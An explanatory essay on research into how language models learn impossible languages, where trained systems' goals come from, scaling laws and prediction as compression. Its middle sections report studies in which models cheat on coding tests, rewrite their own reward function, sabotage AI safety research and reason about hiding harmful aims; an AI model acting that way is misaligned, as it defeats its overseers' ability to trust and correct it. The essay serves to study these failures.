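A model that learned grammar perfectly from text could still be a poor guide to human language if it would have learned any other rules just as well. In March 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT and similar programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". They linked to only one experiment, from 2020, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, learned to match verbs with their subjects even in text with partly reversed sentences.

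An *impossible language* breaks a rule that linguists say every human language follows. The usual example of such a rule is that grammar depends on how words group into phrases, as in forming English questions, and never on counting words. A language that always put *not* exactly three words after the verb would break this rule.

A theory of human language should explain why the world's languages share such rules and why children find them so quickly. Chomsky attributes both to an innate grammar that excludes the alternatives. A learner that picks up every language equally well would explain neither. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) quotes an email in which Chomsky compared such a learner to a theory of physics that consists of the words "Anything goes". That theory is consistent with every law of nature, but also with everything physically impossible.

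Training can favour some solutions without anyone designing it to, as when gradient descent finds small weights. So although the prediction seemed safe because engineers don't build grammar into language models, only experiments can show whether training favours human languages.

### Altering one sentence

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) made impossible languages by applying a rule to every sentence of an English text. The table illustrates this with a version of one of their examples. Whole words are moved in the table, but the experiments moved tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text.

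| Language | The sentence | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| English | He cleans his very messy bookshelf | None |
| Full reversal | bookshelf messy very his cleans He | Last word first |
| Partial reversal | He cleans his R bookshelf messy very | Reverse whatever follows a randomly placed marker, R |
| Local shuffle | his He cleans bookshelf very messy | Reorder every group of three in the same way |
| Even-odd shuffle | He his messy cleans very bookshelf | Every other word first, then the rest |
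| Fixed shuffle | messy He bookshelf cleans very his | One arbitrary order for all six-word sentences, another for all seven-word sentences, and so on |
| Random shuffle | very bookshelf He messy his cleans | A new random order for every sentence |
| Counting | He clean his very messy bookshelf S | Put the singular marker, S, four words after the verb |

The reversed and counting languages contain extra markers, so each needs its own control. The control for reversals is English with an added R that changes nothing, and the control for counting is English with the marker right after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf".

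### GPT-2 on altered English

Kallini and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 from scratch five times on each language, using about 100 million words of text. They measured its perplexity on 10,000 new sentences in the same language. Random shuffling gave the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles, where larger groups gave higher perplexity than smaller ones. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Reversals came much closer to their control, and the counting languages differed very little from theirs.

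In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested GPT-2 on the same alterations, using a smaller text. The model's perplexity was 23.2 for English, 30.3 for the even-odd shuffle, 36.8 for a fixed shuffle and 42.7 for random shuffling.

Counting rules interest linguists most, so Kallini and colleagues examined them more closely. They measured the *surprisal* of the marker, which is the model's loss on that one token. Surprisal was lowest when the marker came right after the verb. The models also learned to predict the marker four places later, but less well, and they did better when the rule counted tokens than when it counted words.

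The researchers also swapped activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects to find where the model represented the difference. In all three languages, it represented the difference at the subject in the early layers and at the last token before the marker in later ones. GPT-2 had therefore learned the same solution for the natural rule and the counting rules, but learned it sooner for the natural one.

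### Counting or distance?

In the test of counting, the marker is next to the verb in the control and four words away in the counting language. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objected that this comparison can't separate the effect of counting from the effect of distance.

A fairer comparison would use a rule that also separates the marker from the verb but depends on phrases, such as putting the marker after the verb's object. Both rules put the marker in the same place in the messy bookshelf sentence, because "his very messy bookshelf" is four words long. But in "He clean his bookshelf every Sunday morning", the phrase rule puts S after *bookshelf*, while the counting rule puts it between *Sunday* and *morning*. If language models resemble people, they should learn the phrase rule more easily.

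Hunter's objection leaves open whether they do. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) say he recognises this. In December 2025, Kallini and Potts still listed this question as future work in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*.

### Beyond English

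Yang and colleagues (not the group that trained models on a child's amount of text) repeated the experiment in 12 languages. They used translations of the same sentences, about 10 million words in English, and altered each language in nine ways. In every language except Italian, the natural version had lower perplexity than all nine altered versions at every point they checked. Italian with each pair of tokens swapped had very slightly lower perplexity than real Italian, though the difference could be due to chance. For some light shuffles in other languages, the natural version's advantage faded late in training.

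However, no single perplexity threshold separated natural languages from altered ones. Ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its tokens shuffled within each group of three.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no reliable preference for natural text even when each language was compared only with altered versions of itself. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages with six alterations each. The natural version was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about the 27 expected by chance. Swapping neighbouring tokens made the text harder in eight of the nine languages. But reversing the whole sentence made it no harder in seven, and swapping the first and third tokens also made it no harder in seven.

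The two studies used different texts, tokenization and training settings. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that such choices could have changed the result but argue that a bias toward human languages shouldn't depend on them. Their count also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and many of their learning curves were nearly identical. Yang and colleagues matched the content across languages and trained each model three times, so their result is the better evidence that GPT-2 learns a natural language more easily than a scrambled version of it. The evidence is much less consistent for reversals.

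### When perplexity measures learning

Both groups compared perplexities, but a text can be hard to predict even for a model that has learned everything there is to learn about it. The average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, has two parts:

log(perplexity) = H + D,

where H is the unpredictability of the text itself and D is how far the model falls short of the best possible predictor. Only D measures how well the model has learned.

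Random shuffling raises the entropy, H. Six different words have 720 possible orders, so even a learner that knew which six were coming would have a perplexity of 720^(1/6), or about 3, per word from the order alone. No learner could do better, so high perplexity here isn't a sign of poor learning.

Reversals and fixed shuffles don't change the entropy H of a whole sentence, because each English sentence has exactly one altered version and anyone who knows the rule can recover the original. If GPT-2 has a higher perplexity on one of these languages than on its control, it has learned that language less well. This makes Kallini and colleagues' comparisons sounder than comparisons between Russian and English, which may differ in H.

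Yang and colleagues found a case where a difference in H was probably misleading. They rearranged noun phrases into orders that no known language uses, as in "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot". The rearranged text had lower perplexity than the natural text in all four languages they tested, although English was the only one with any statistically significant differences. Real English usually puts the number before the adjective but also allows "a beautiful five days", whereas the invented language never varies its order. English rewritten to always follow its own usual order also had lower perplexity than real English.

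They therefore added a test that depends less on H. They showed each model pairs of sentences, one in the natural order and one in the invented order, and counted how often it gave the higher probability to the order it had been trained on. For the two orders found in no known language, models trained on natural text passed this test more often than those trained on the invented order. GPT-2 may therefore have a slight preference for human-like orders, even though perplexity did not show it.

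Leivada and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that a model can give a sentence low probability because its meaning is strange, not only because its grammar is bad. They gave eight models sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending to *water cold*, *cold tears* or *cold laptops*. Only *water cold* breaks a rule of grammar, but absurd endings like *cold laptops* raised surprisal (which rises as probability falls) more. The objection is strongest against tests that infer grammatical knowledge from one pair of sentences. It is weaker when researchers train separate models on the same sentences with the words in different orders, because the content doesn't change.

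### Refutation or partial match

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, think that a model lacks the human bias if it learns even one impossible language well. GPT-2 learned several almost as easily as English, including a partly reversed one that Bowers and Mitchell had devised. The hardest language was random, so there was nothing to learn. The fixed shuffles amount to a separate arbitrary language for every sentence length, and any learner would find many languages harder than one. Theorems also guarantee that a learner that does well on some kinds of data does badly on others, so it is unsurprising that a model learns some languages badly.

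They were responding to Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who concluded from the same studies that language models "have inductive biases that align with human language". Futrell and Mahowald's case is stronger than this reply suggests. The local and even-odd shuffles apply one reversible rule to sentences of every length, so they aren't hard because of randomness or because they combine many languages. GPT-2 still learned them less well than English, and it did worse as the groups of shuffled words got larger.

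They explain this by *information locality*, the tendency in human languages for words that help predict one another to be close together. People process speech as it arrives and can't hold much of it in memory, so such languages are easier for them. A model trained to predict the next token also learns such languages more easily, although nobody gave it any grammar. Some of what linguists attribute to innate grammar might therefore come from a more general pressure on anything that processes words in sequence.

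Kallini and Potts add that a model can be a useful tool even where it differs from people. Linguists have few other ways to study impossible languages. Migration and contact have shaped the languages that exist, adults in experiments already speak a language, and raising a child on an impossible one would be unethical. Researchers can instead change a model and see whether the languages it learns most easily become more like human ones. For example, GPT-2 has nearly perfect memory for recent words, and a version with worse memory might learn counting rules less easily. Kallini and Potts also think learning a language is a matter of degree, for people as well as models.

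This is a good defence of models as tools, but making it means conceding that current models aren't adequate theories of how people learn language. Bowers and Mitchell's refutation depends on people being unable to learn the languages that GPT-2 learns easily, and the evidence for that is thin. Chemla and Nefdt describe an experiment in which volunteers learned rules of a foreign language, some based on structure and others on word position, and then went into a brain scanner. Ziv and colleagues cite this work as evidence that different brain regions process the two kinds of rule. That would show that people process rules based on word position differently, but not that they can't learn them.

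### Larger models

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has about a thousandth as many weights as some later models. Jia and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion weights. The table shows how much each alteration raised perplexity above its control's.

| Alteration | GPT-2, 0.1 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
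| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Counting words | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can master impossible languages as long as the alteration that produced the language is reversible. They think larger models depend less on grammar and more on meaning. But they counted every reversibly altered language as keeping its full meaning, so their results can't separate the effect of meaning from the effect of predictable order.

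The effect of size is also hard to separate from that of pretraining. The Llama and Qwen models had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before the researchers fine-tuned them on the altered languages. A model that knows English has to learn only the rule that turns it into the new language, much as an English speaker might learn to read sentences backwards. Chomsky's claim was about learning a first language, so to test it at this scale, someone would have to train large models from scratch on each altered text.

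The table suggests that size isn't the main cause. The smallest Qwen model has a sixth as many weights as the Llama model, but its penalties are smaller for every alteration. Qwen's developers used about 18 trillion tokens for pretraining and Llama's about 9 trillion, though the two families also differ in other ways. Within the Qwen family, whose models were all trained on the same amount of text, increasing the number of weights 28-fold lowered the penalty for a fixed shuffle only from 21.8% to 17.0%, and all of that drop came with the last increase in size.

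The perplexities behind these percentages also look too low. The largest Qwen model scored 3.44 on randomly shuffled text. For a sentence of ten different words, about the average length in this dataset, guessing the order alone should give a perplexity of about 4.5. The average perplexity may include many very short sentences, or filler that any model predicts easily. Filler would shrink all the percentages, but dividing the increase in loss by the control's loss corrects for it. On that measure, the penalty for a fixed shuffle doesn't shrink, at 15% for GPT-2 and 17% for the largest Qwen model. The penalty for counting still falls, from 9% to 1%.

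### The prediction and what models can do

The claim of "equal facility" was wrong for small transformers on shuffled text. It was closer to the truth for reversals and counting, which are the most informative cases about grammar, and it may be right for recurrent networks. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2, a transformer, and recurrent networks on English, on reversed English and on a language where the number of words in a sentence determines where *not* goes. GPT-2 did worst on reversed English, with a loss up to 2.25 times as high as on natural English, while the recurrent networks showed little difference. This evidence is weak because Wang and Ma trained each model only once per condition, and because other studies found only small penalties for reversal.

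Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull described the supposed failure as a lack of "the most critical capacity of any intelligence", the ability to say what could not be the case. But a network that learns backwards English as easily as English has an ability people may lack. This would make it a worse model of a child, but no worse at translating or answering questions. Programming languages also follow rules that no spoken language has, so a learner that could acquire only human grammars would be useless for writing code. GPT-2 was the weakest model Jia and colleagues tested, and also the most human-like in this respect, because it had the most trouble with counting rules.

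## Evolution and reward: where a trained system's goals come from

Training made some languages easier for GPT-2 than others, although nobody intended it to, and it might also give a system goals that nobody chose. Two predictions about such goals come from other fields. In biology, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans use contraception, so training may also produce systems that want something other than what they were selected for. In psychology and economics, animals and employees work for rewards, which suggests that a system trained by reward will want reward. These predictions conflict, since the system adopts the target of its training as its own goal only in the second.

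### The argument from human evolution

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses evolution to illustrate a problem with training. Gradient descent searches for a network that scores well on some objective. That network may itself search for ways to reach a goal, and the goal can differ from the objective as long as pursuing it leads to good scores in training. In the comparison, evolution is the outer search, and its objective is *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly how well an organism passes on its genes, either through its own offspring or by helping relatives. Human brains are the inner searchers, and they pursue things like food and sex.

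Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) gives a reason to expect this problem to grow with ability. False beliefs get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing corrects a goal that matches the intended one in training and differs from it elsewhere. Human reasoning therefore carried over from the savannah to Moon landings, while human behaviour became less directed at reproductive fitness. Yudkowsky expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. His colleague Nate Soares calls the moment this happens the "sharp left turn".

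In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that humans regularly trade fitness for other things, which Soares thinks should be uncontroversial. The second is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way humans care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Most of the dispute is about whether human history supports anything like the second claim.

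### Evolution builds the learner, and training fills it

Pope's objection is that evolution and gradient descent change different things. He divides any learning system into three levels.

| What the level does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Brain activity | Activations |

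Evolution works on the first level and gradient descent on the second. Pope's example is ice cream. Ancestors who ate sugar and fat had more children, so evolution built brains in which sugar and fat trigger a reward. Someone who eats ice cream today gets that reward and learns to want more. This person learned the preference in the modern world and was never trained on ancestral foods such as gazelle meat. The matching case in AI is running the same training code twice on different data, and it's no surprise if the two resulting systems behave differently. Pope concludes that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. He grants that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

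Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In other animals, nearly everything learned through those updates is lost at death. If human culture preserves even one part in 10,000, knowledge still accumulates about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. AI developers don't run billions of learning steps and then delete the result before each change to the training code, so Pope doesn't expect AI to make a similar jump for this reason. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers can learn nothing from its accidents.

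Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since the causes are never quite the same. Pope replied in the comments that we learn nothing from a similar outcome when the causes are completely different. Pope's argument is stronger if the question is how likely or how severe a failure will be. But evolution can still refute a general claim, such as that selecting for something always produces a mind that wants it, because one counterexample is enough, whatever its causes.

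### Did evolution have a target?

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, doubts that evolution selected humans for fitness. Suppose someone breeds moths for pale wings by letting mostly pale moths reproduce. The moths carry 120 copies of a gene variant for pale wings and 80 copies of one for dark wings, and their offspring carry 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of the pale variant is 5,400 / 120 = 45, and that of the dark variant is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. The breeder selected for paleness, and these fitness values measure how strong that selection was.

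Birds in England selected for pale wild moths until soot blackened the cities, and for dark ones afterwards. On this view, evolution selected humans for particular traits, such as caring for their children, and most people still have them. Family size also varied long before modern contraception, and foragers had fewer children than farmers. Developers who train a network to classify pictures keep the target fixed, so Sotala thinks the analogy between evolution and training, if it holds at all, suggests that AI systems will stay closer to their training than humans did to what evolution selected for.

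One reply is that the moths changed colour *because* colour affected survival, which makes survival the more constant target. A second reply is that the same drives can produce different behaviour. Curiosity and the fear of death once led people to learn which plants were safe to eat, and later helped lead them to eradicate smallpox. If an AI's goals are that abstract, they could remain unchanged after training and still produce actions that nobody saw during it.

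Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, reads the same history as a success, because there are so many humans. Both readings depend on which goal one assigns to evolution, a question that has no factual answer.

### The designer who went away

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, offers the strongest reply to Pope because he accepts Pope's three levels and uses them to revise the analogy. He replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary designer who created human brains 100,000 years ago and wanted humans to have high fitness. Ev writes a learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, as a programmer writes training code and a reward function. She tests her humans in Africa, sees them eat well and raise children, and then leaves.

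When Ev returns today, she finds video games, hormonal birth control and drugs that suppress the hunger she gave humans. The drives still work as she built them, but humans have used their growing knowledge to change their surroundings, and sometimes the drives themselves. Ev never made fitness an explicit goal. If she had, Byrnes remarks, people would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. The omission hardly mattered in her test, when nobody had heard of fitness, but it matters more as humans gain more ways to satisfy their drives without increasing their fitness.

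Ev is fictional, so nobody can say whether she would be pleased, but she would certainly be surprised. Byrnes expects an AI that keeps discovering things on its own to surprise its programmers in the same way, because no test can include options that nobody has invented yet. He grants that programmers can supervise an AI far more closely than Ev supervised humans, so how much of the warning applies depends on how long an AI works unchecked.

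The evolution analogy still supports a modest claim, that a learner can do what its designer wants in training without acquiring the designer's purpose, and that the difference may appear only when circumstances change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides direct evidence of this in networks. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the right-hand end. Pope's objection doesn't apply here, because this was one trained system in two environments. But the failure occurred in a simple game and doesn't suggest that a language model's goals will go badly wrong.

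### Does a system trained by reward want reward?

A rat presses a lever for food, and a salesperson on commission sells more. Both already want what they are offered and can learn how to get it, which is why rewards work so well in psychology and economics. A network doesn't eat or spend its reward. In one of the simplest methods of training by reward, the program changes the weights θ by

η · R · ∇ log π(a | s),

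where π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and η is the step size. Suppose a network has two possible actions, each with a score of 0 and therefore a probability of 50%. It takes the first and the reward is 1. If η is 1 and training adjusts the scores directly, the first score rises by 0.5 and the second falls by 0.5, so the first action now has a probability of 73%. With a reward of 0, nothing would have changed. The reward sets the size of the change, and the network may never receive it as an input.

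Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues from this that reward can shape a system's behaviour without becoming what the system seeks. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to it, such as recognising and grabbing rubbish. If the robot comes to care about putting rubbish away and later works out what the button does, it has little reason to seize the button. Pressing it would train the robot to press it again, and the robot would then put away less rubbish.

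People who expect reward-seeking often argue that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for fitness but did not produce minds that seek it. Pope's objection does not refute this kind of counterexample. Selecting for reward selects equally for everything that accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches the one red object in a room, training favours a robot that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward.

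The argument depends on the training method. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of methods. Some of these methods calculate the total future reward available from each state. If a state five steps away offers a reward of 100 and each step reduces its value by 10%, it is worth 100 × 0.9⁵ = 59 now, so the system will go there even if it has never been rewarded for it. Turner says his claim about what systems seek applies mainly to methods like the one in the formula, and he accepts that AIXI, which plans for reward by design, is an exception. He thinks real systems can't explore thoroughly enough for the mathematical guarantees to apply.

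Turner has since found a weakness in his 2022 argument, which assumed that a system would develop other goals before it had any concept of reward. A language model learns about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, from text before training by reward begins, so that training could strengthen reward-seeking reasoning from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still doesn't expect it to arise without deliberate encouragement.

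### Cheating is not the same as wanting the score

Researchers use *reward hacking* to mean two things. A model may find an unintended way to score well, such as writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Or it may interfere with the scoring itself because its goal is a higher score. The first is common, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reproduced it by adapting simple grid worlds, built to study safety, for language models. Further training by reward didn't correct the failures, which the paper attributes to combining an imperfect score with a capable model, whatever the details of training.

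The second is rare so far. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic trained versions of Claude on tasks they could game, from flattering a user's political views to more sophisticated and serious cheating, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. By Turner's count, they rewrote it in 8 of about 33,000 trials. This supports his view, though not conclusively, because a model could have reward as its goal and still not come up with tampering. A model's written reasoning can also mislead, since mentions of getting a high reward may only refer to doing the task well.

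### When cheating spread to other behaviour

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the program early with a signal that reports success. They then used rewards to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where these cheats were possible, and it learned to cheat, as expected.

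Other misbehaviour increased at the point in training when cheating rose sharply. When the researchers asked the model to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly reply. It also cooperated with people who had malicious plans. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but problems remained on longer tasks with tools.

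The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that described cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Preventing the cheating also worked, as Pope's advice would suggest, and so did more varied safety training. These rates don't show how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers had taught the model how to cheat and chosen tasks where it could.

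The reward analogy predicts the cheating but little else. Training did not reward the model for sabotaging safety research, and giving the model permission to cheat did not remove the rewards for cheating. If the misbehaviour came from a desire for reward, it should have been about as common with permission as without it.

The evolution analogy is slightly better because it predicts unintended behaviour in new situations, but it doesn't predict sabotage in particular. It also gives no reason to expect one sentence to make such a difference, because nothing in evolution corresponds to telling an organism that a behaviour is allowed.

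Turner's account fits the result, at least in hindsight. Reward may have strengthened a willingness to break rules when the model lacked permission, and a willingness to follow the prompt when it had permission. The earlier experiments with insecure code were a better guide than either analogy, because in those too, presenting the code as teaching material had largely prevented the broad misbehaviour.

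Ordinary experience of people would also have suggested the right answer. The Anthropic researchers compare giving a model permission to cheat with a party game in which players have to lie, since lying in the game doesn't make anyone a liar. That comparison may work because the model learned from human writing, in which cheating is a sign of bad character only if it breaks the rules.

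## Ideas from other fields that held up

The comparison with a party game led to the right answer about permission to cheat, but not to a numerical prediction. Other ideas, from statistical physics, information theory, economics and educational testing, have held up in more detail, as formulas that researchers could check against measurements. The same four questions apply to them.

### A peak that physicists found first

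Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following any one molecule. This works because averages over a huge number of parts hardly vary. In the 1980s some physicists took the same approach to learning. They expected a simple network's average error to depend mainly on the ratio of training examples to adjustable weights, provided both numbers are large. For example, the formula for linear regression gives the same error, about 10.1, for 100 examples and 110 weights as for 1,000 examples and 1,100 weights.

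Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in a letter to the journal titled *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, corrected Belkin and colleagues' claim that earlier researchers had overlooked double descent. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues fitted minimum-norm classifiers to artificial data and found double descent as they added training examples. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, in certain settings with very many weights, the error peaks when the number of training examples equals the number of weights, and falls on either side. These physicists varied the number of examples, while Belkin's group varied the size of the model. Robert Duin published curves for real data in 2000 that also varied the size of the model.

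The premise holds for modern networks because they have many weights and many examples. But the peak also depends on the fitting method. Support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, showed no peak in Duin's experiments. Loog and colleagues mention learning curves with several peaks, which the simple theory doesn't predict.

### Power laws for the loss

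Physicists are also used to *power laws*, in which multiplying one quantity by ten multiplies another by a fixed factor. Such laws are common in physical systems that look alike at every scale. Although nobody had shown that neural networks are such systems, the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the pretraining loss of language models falls along power laws over many orders of magnitude. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), other researchers soon found similar laws in many other domains.

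The best-known version came in 2022 from DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is a floor that no amount of training can get below, because some of any text is unpredictable. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to many small training runs. A developer can then predict the loss of a large run before paying for it.

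Suppose the floor is 1.7, the other two terms are 0.4 each, and α is 0.3. The loss is then 2.5. A model ten times larger halves the second term, so the loss falls to 2.3, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 2.2. However large the model gets, the loss stays above 2.1 unless the developer also adds data.

Leaving out the floor makes the forecast too optimistic. A plain power law through 2.5 and 2.3 would predict 2.12 for the third model instead of 2.2. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports this error in real models, where a law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion weights. Adding a floor cut the average error on held-out models from 22.0% to 5.9% in one series and from 22.1% to 10.2% in another.

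A more serious mistake concerned how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Kaplan's group concluded that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of the computation, while the Chinchilla group put the power at about 0.5. With a hundred times as much computation, a developer following the first rule would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text, while one following the second would increase both tenfold. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio of 20 tokens per weight became a rule of thumb.

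In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song traced most of the disagreement to how Kaplan's group counted weights. The group had left out the embedding weights, which turn each token into a list of numbers. In Pearce and Song's formula, these make up half of a model with about 20 million weights but only 3% of one with 1.6 billion, so leaving them out distorts the sizes of small models most. Pearce and Song simulated models that obeyed the Chinchilla law. When they counted the weights as Kaplan's group had and used the same small sizes, they got a power close to 0.73. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) used about a thousand times more computation and found that another cause was the length of the warm-up, the opening phase in which the step size rises.

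Researchers have since found where the Chinchilla formula fails. It treats the effects of model size and data as separate. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show that this leads to systematic errors when a model has very little data or far more than usual. Their law lets the two effects interact, and with a better choice of small runs it predicts the remaining runs using about a tenth of the computation. The Chinchilla formula also assumes that the model sees each token only once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, so it needs changing when developers repeat data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) had to exclude the runs with the least training because they didn't yet follow a power law.

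*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that general-purpose curve fitting predicted held-out runs better than the Chinchilla formula did. Under both methods, it was still best to divide additional computation about equally between model size and data, so the practical advice holds even if the formula is only an approximation. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that, with careful tuning, scaling laws appear even in models with a few million weights, though it advises caution in extrapolating from such small models. All these laws predict the loss, and what a model can do may change suddenly even while its loss falls smoothly.

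### Why prediction and compression are the same task

An information theorist expects anything that predicts text well to compress it well. In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that the best code gives an event of probability p a length of log₂(1/p) bits, so likely events get shorter codes than unlikely ones. A language model's loss is the same quantity in different units, with a loss of 0.69 equal to one bit. This reasoning applies to any system that gives each possible next symbol a probability, including a neural network.

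*Arithmetic coding* turns the probabilities into a file. Suppose a model reads "cat" one letter at a time and assigns a probability of ½ to *c*, ½ to *a* after *c*, and ¼ to *t* after *ca*. The coder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a share as wide as its probability. If *c* has the lower half, the coder keeps 0 to 0.5. If *a* then has the upper half of that range, the coder keeps 0.25 to 0.5, and if *t* has the lowest quarter of what is left, it keeps 0.25 to 0.3125.

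That range is 1/16 wide, and the four binary digits 0100 are enough to identify it. Shannon's formula also gives four bits for a probability of 1/16. The receiver runs the same model and recovers the word one letter at a time by checking which letter's share contains the number. Better predictions would have made the final range wider and the code shorter.

The equivalence also means that a compressor can be used to predict. If adding the letter *e* makes a compressed file two bits longer, the compressor has in effect given *e* a probability of ¼. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used such probabilities to generate text, images and sound with gzip, an ordinary compression program, though its images were much noisier than those from a language model.

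They also tested how well language models compress one-gigabyte files. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG is a standard format for images and FLAC for audio.

| Compressor | Images | Speech | Wikipedia | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 100.0% |
| PNG | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% | 100.0% |
| FLAC | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% | 107.8% |
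| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.0% | 224.0% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 48.0% | 21.0% | 8.3% | 100.8% |

Chinchilla, a language model trained on text, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The abstract of Delétang and colleagues' paper reports that it shrank images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. They think the model learns the patterns in each sample from the part it has already processed. The images were small greyscale patches of 2,048 pixels, so the result doesn't show that Chinchilla would beat PNG on whole colour photographs.

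Shannon's theorem links how well a model compresses data to how well it predicts that data, but it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on text will do well on images. The small transformer compressed Wikipedia well but roughly doubled the size of everything else, so it must also have predicted images badly.

Chinchilla isn't a practical compressor either, because the receiver needs a copy of the model. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, so counting them raises the compressed size of each one-gigabyte file to about 14,000% of the original. Based on the table, someone would have to send about 580 gigabytes of Wikipedia text before Chinchilla beat gzip.

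The audio result has proved narrower than it seemed. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) repeated the method with Llama 2 on more kinds of recording. FLAC compressed the files more in nearly every case, including music and birdsong. The language model did better on SC09, a set of spoken digits, where it made the files 1.8 times smaller and FLAC saved nothing. These results don't affect the equivalence of prediction and compression, but they seem to weaken the hope that a text model can predict any kind of data.

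### Measuring Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about the difficulty of managing Britain's money supply. A central bank may find that some measure of money moves with inflation, but when it starts to base policy on that measure, banks and their customers change their behaviour and the connection weakens. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

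Goodhart's law applies when there is strong pressure to raise an imperfect measure. Training by reward meets this condition when the scorer is a *reward model*, a network fitted to a limited number of human ratings. An economist would expect the true quality of the answers to rise at first and then level off or fall.

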